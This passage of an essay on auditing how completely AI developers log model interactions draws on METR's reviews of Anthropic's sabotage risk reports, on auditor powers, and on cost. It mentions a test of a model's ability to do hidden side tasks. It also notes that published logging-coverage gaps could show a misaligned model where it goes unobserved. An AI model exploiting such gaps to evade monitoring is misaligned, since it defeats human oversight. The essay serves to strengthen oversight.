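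METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a method that a log auditor could copy. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked the company to let its employees see the answers. It then wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers, but by the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, and METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

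The follow-up questions worked better. Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction is evidence of good faith, but METR depended on Anthropic to find the error. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

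Anthropic's argument relied partly on not having found any concerning incidents. METR advised the company to make this claim more convincing by putting more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and by sharing them with reviewers, advice that applies directly to logs.

For the March 2026 review, METR asked more than two dozen questions and resolved several points in private correspondence. One answer disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out hidden side tasks. The problems meant the model had probably done worse than reported, which was mildly reassuring, but they also made METR expect more undetected errors elsewhere.

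METR also examined the finding in Anthropic's risk report that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. METR could raise this concern only because Anthropic had kept the original answers and published them in a separate document.

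Anthropic supplied more evidence for a later report on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists an internal review and some results of internal monitoring. The public saw less than this, but selected results can't show how complete the underlying records are.

### Who could do the audit, and with what powers?

A company's internal auditors are the obvious people to start with. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a team that reports to the board and has wide access to internal information. Logging is among the things the team should examine, according to the paper, and auditing the systems around a model can reveal "whether logging captures relevant interactions". The paper rates the cost of auditing these systems as medium, because ordinary IT audit skills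 mostly transfer and logging systems change more slowly than models.

Internal auditors know where the records are, but the company pays them. They can make their work more credible by bringing in outside specialists, or by leaving the sampling and planted tests to an outside firm. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance of frontier developers covered company-wide controls.

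Outside reviewers have had access mainly because companies agreed to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* aims for independent review of its risk reports. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't done so. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for future access.

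Several newer arrangements could strengthen auditors' position. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The White House accord of the same month provides for external auditors but is voluntary. Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028, and California's registry of auditors could make qualified auditors easier to find. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

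An audit under any of these arrangements will be useful for this purpose only if its terms include log coverage. The auditor needs four powers:

- to get totals directly from finance staff, cloud hosts, customers and testing partners;
- to choose the samples and request old records at short notice;
- to plant tests without telling the logging team;
- to publish the coverage of each class and the unexplained gaps, even if the company dislikes the result.

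The last power isn't guaranteed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March 2026 review. It didn't, and METR rephrased only one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact a report but not block it. A coverage audit needs that change, because companies could otherwise publish good results and block bad ones.

An evaluator embedded in the company but without access to billing totals could check less than an auditor who visited for a week with all four powers. A legally required annual audit would achieve little if the company decided which interactions the audit covered and picked the samples.

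### Secrets, security and cost

Developers have reasonable objections to outside audits. Token totals can reveal how much business a company does, and chip usage can reveal the scale of its research. Logs contain customers' files and unreleased work, so each additional person with access increases the risk of theft.

A coverage audit exposes less sensitive material than a safety review because it needs counts and identifiers more than text. Gomez and colleagues list tiered access, clean rooms, and limits on time and volume as ways to protect such material. In a clean room, the auditor would match coded identifiers on the company's own isolated machine and leave with only a table of totals. With tiered access, the whole audit team could see those totals, but only one or two approved people could open the unmatched transcripts. A limit on volume would prevent someone with a stolen account from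 copying the entire log.

Redaction hasn't been a major obstacle in METR's reviews. Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and asked for comments on the redactions, which METR found reasonable. In March 2026, METR judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages in full would harm Anthropic without adding much to public understanding, though Anthropic could safely release some information from one of them.

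The strongest security objection is to publishing the coverage figures themselves. If a company reveals that it logs only 2% of a certain kind of traffic, a dishonest employee, and possibly a misaligned model, can learn where their actions are unlikely to be logged. Anthropic gives a similar reason for redacting parts of its roadmap. A sensible compromise is to give the exact figures to the auditor and the board, and publish only a broad band for each class of traffic, such as "above 99%" or "below 90%". The company could delay publishing a serious gap until it had fixed it, but only up to a fixed date, since otherwise it could keep an unfixed gap secret indefinitely.

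Cost is a weaker objection for a large developer. Suppose two engineers spend three weeks (240 hours) extracting and matching a month's records. Planting 300 tests at ten minutes each takes another 50 hours, and investigating 200 unmatched entries at half an hour each takes 100. At $300 an hour, the 390 hours would cost $117,000, less than a third of the cost of METR's model time at OpenAI. The first audit would probably cost more, because many companies' records don't share identifiers and someone would have to fix that.

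A small firm that only uses other companies' models can run a much simpler check by comparing the token count on its supplier's invoice with the count in its own log each month, separately for each access key. This might take an afternoon, and it would catch the common case in which someone set up a new service and never turned logging on. It wouldn't catch an employee who used a personal account, because the firm doesn't receive that account's invoice.
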